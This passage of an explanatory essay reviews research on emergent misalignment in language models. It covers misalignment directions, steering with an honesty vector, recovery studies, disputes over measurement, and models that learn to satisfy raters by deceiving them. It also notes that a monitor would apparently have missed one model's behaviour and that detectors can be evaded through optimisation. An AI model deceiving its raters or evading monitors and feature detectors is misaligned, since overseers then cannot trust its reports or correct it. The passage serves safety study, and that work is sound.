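Li's group also compared the directions that separate misaligned models from normal ones. In the Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had almost no similarity (−0.04). Low similarity alone is weak evidence that two directions represent different concepts, because very different vectors can have the same effect on a model's answers, as the steering vectors for values did. A more convincing result is that removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned, which is hard to explain if both directions represent one concept of evil.

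The evidence fits a middle position: models have several related concepts of bad conduct, and training affects the nearest ones most. Vetter's strongest features in Gemma 2 also produced different kinds of bad answers to the same prompt, from dreams of being worshipped to rigid rules about gender. For Wentworth's argument, this means feedback can engage concepts broader than its examples but may miss cases the model represents as far from those examples. Developers would have to check whether people also regard those cases as different.

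It is less certain how easily models return to good conduct. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and it recovered after about 40 examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The same control would be worth applying to other reports of quick recovery, including Wang's. The way misalignment is measured is also in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured amount shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

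A model can become misaligned without losing its value concepts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model cut the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent and raised its score on an honesty test above the original model's. The honesty direction therefore still worked after the model had become broadly misaligned, just as Mythos 5 could still recognise harm when asked.

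### What feedback can teach instead

The fourth step could also fail because feedback is never a perfect record of what people want. Suppose raters prefer confident answers, even wrong ones. A model can predict the ratings from its concept of what people value, or from a more detailed concept of what raters reward. The second predicts better, so enough training should favour it. Wentworth thought the model could settle on the first only if the feedback was clear enough to identify human values but too noisy for the model to learn how people had collected it. He warned that feedback might never meet both conditions.

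Shared concepts can make this problem worse. A model needs to understand people well to predict what will satisfy them and what they will fail to notice. Wentworth thought the most likely failure was that developers would keep whichever systems appeared to do what they wanted, and so select for systems that were good at appearing that way. His path includes no way to detect such deception, and a better concept of human approval would make the deception more convincing.

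### What shared concepts would still make easier

Instructions are shorter when a model shares concepts with the people instructing it. A three-word heading stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs because the model already had the concept of an attack. Without that concept, the researchers would have had to list every forbidden action, and the model could still have taken any action they missed. Feedback should also need fewer examples, as it did for Wynn's learners, provided that the model and the people giving feedback agree about which cases are alike.

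Shared concepts would also help people interpret a model's internal states. Wentworth thought researchers might be able to find a model's concept of human values directly and use it as a target, but he doubted they would recognise it, because nobody knows what form it should take. A narrower concept, such as deception or harm to a real person, is more realistic to look for. If models also arrange their concepts similarly, a detector built for one model could work on another, as Murphy and Brostow partly achieved with behavioural traits.

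Such detectors matter most when a model's written reasoning can't be trusted. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a monitor Anthropic used would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning, though invalid, would have seemed to justify its actions. An internal feature might have revealed more. Wang and colleagues used the toxic-persona feature to distinguish misaligned models from normal ones, and it sometimes indicated misalignment before the models' sampled answers showed it. They propose using such features as an early-warning system.

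A detector of this kind is a learned concept, so it can fail under optimisation just as an image classifier can. If developers train a model until its toxic-persona feature stays inactive, the model may learn to misbehave without activating it. Keeping the detector out of training would reduce that risk. But developers who build many models and release the one with the best reading are still optimising against the detector, though more slowly.
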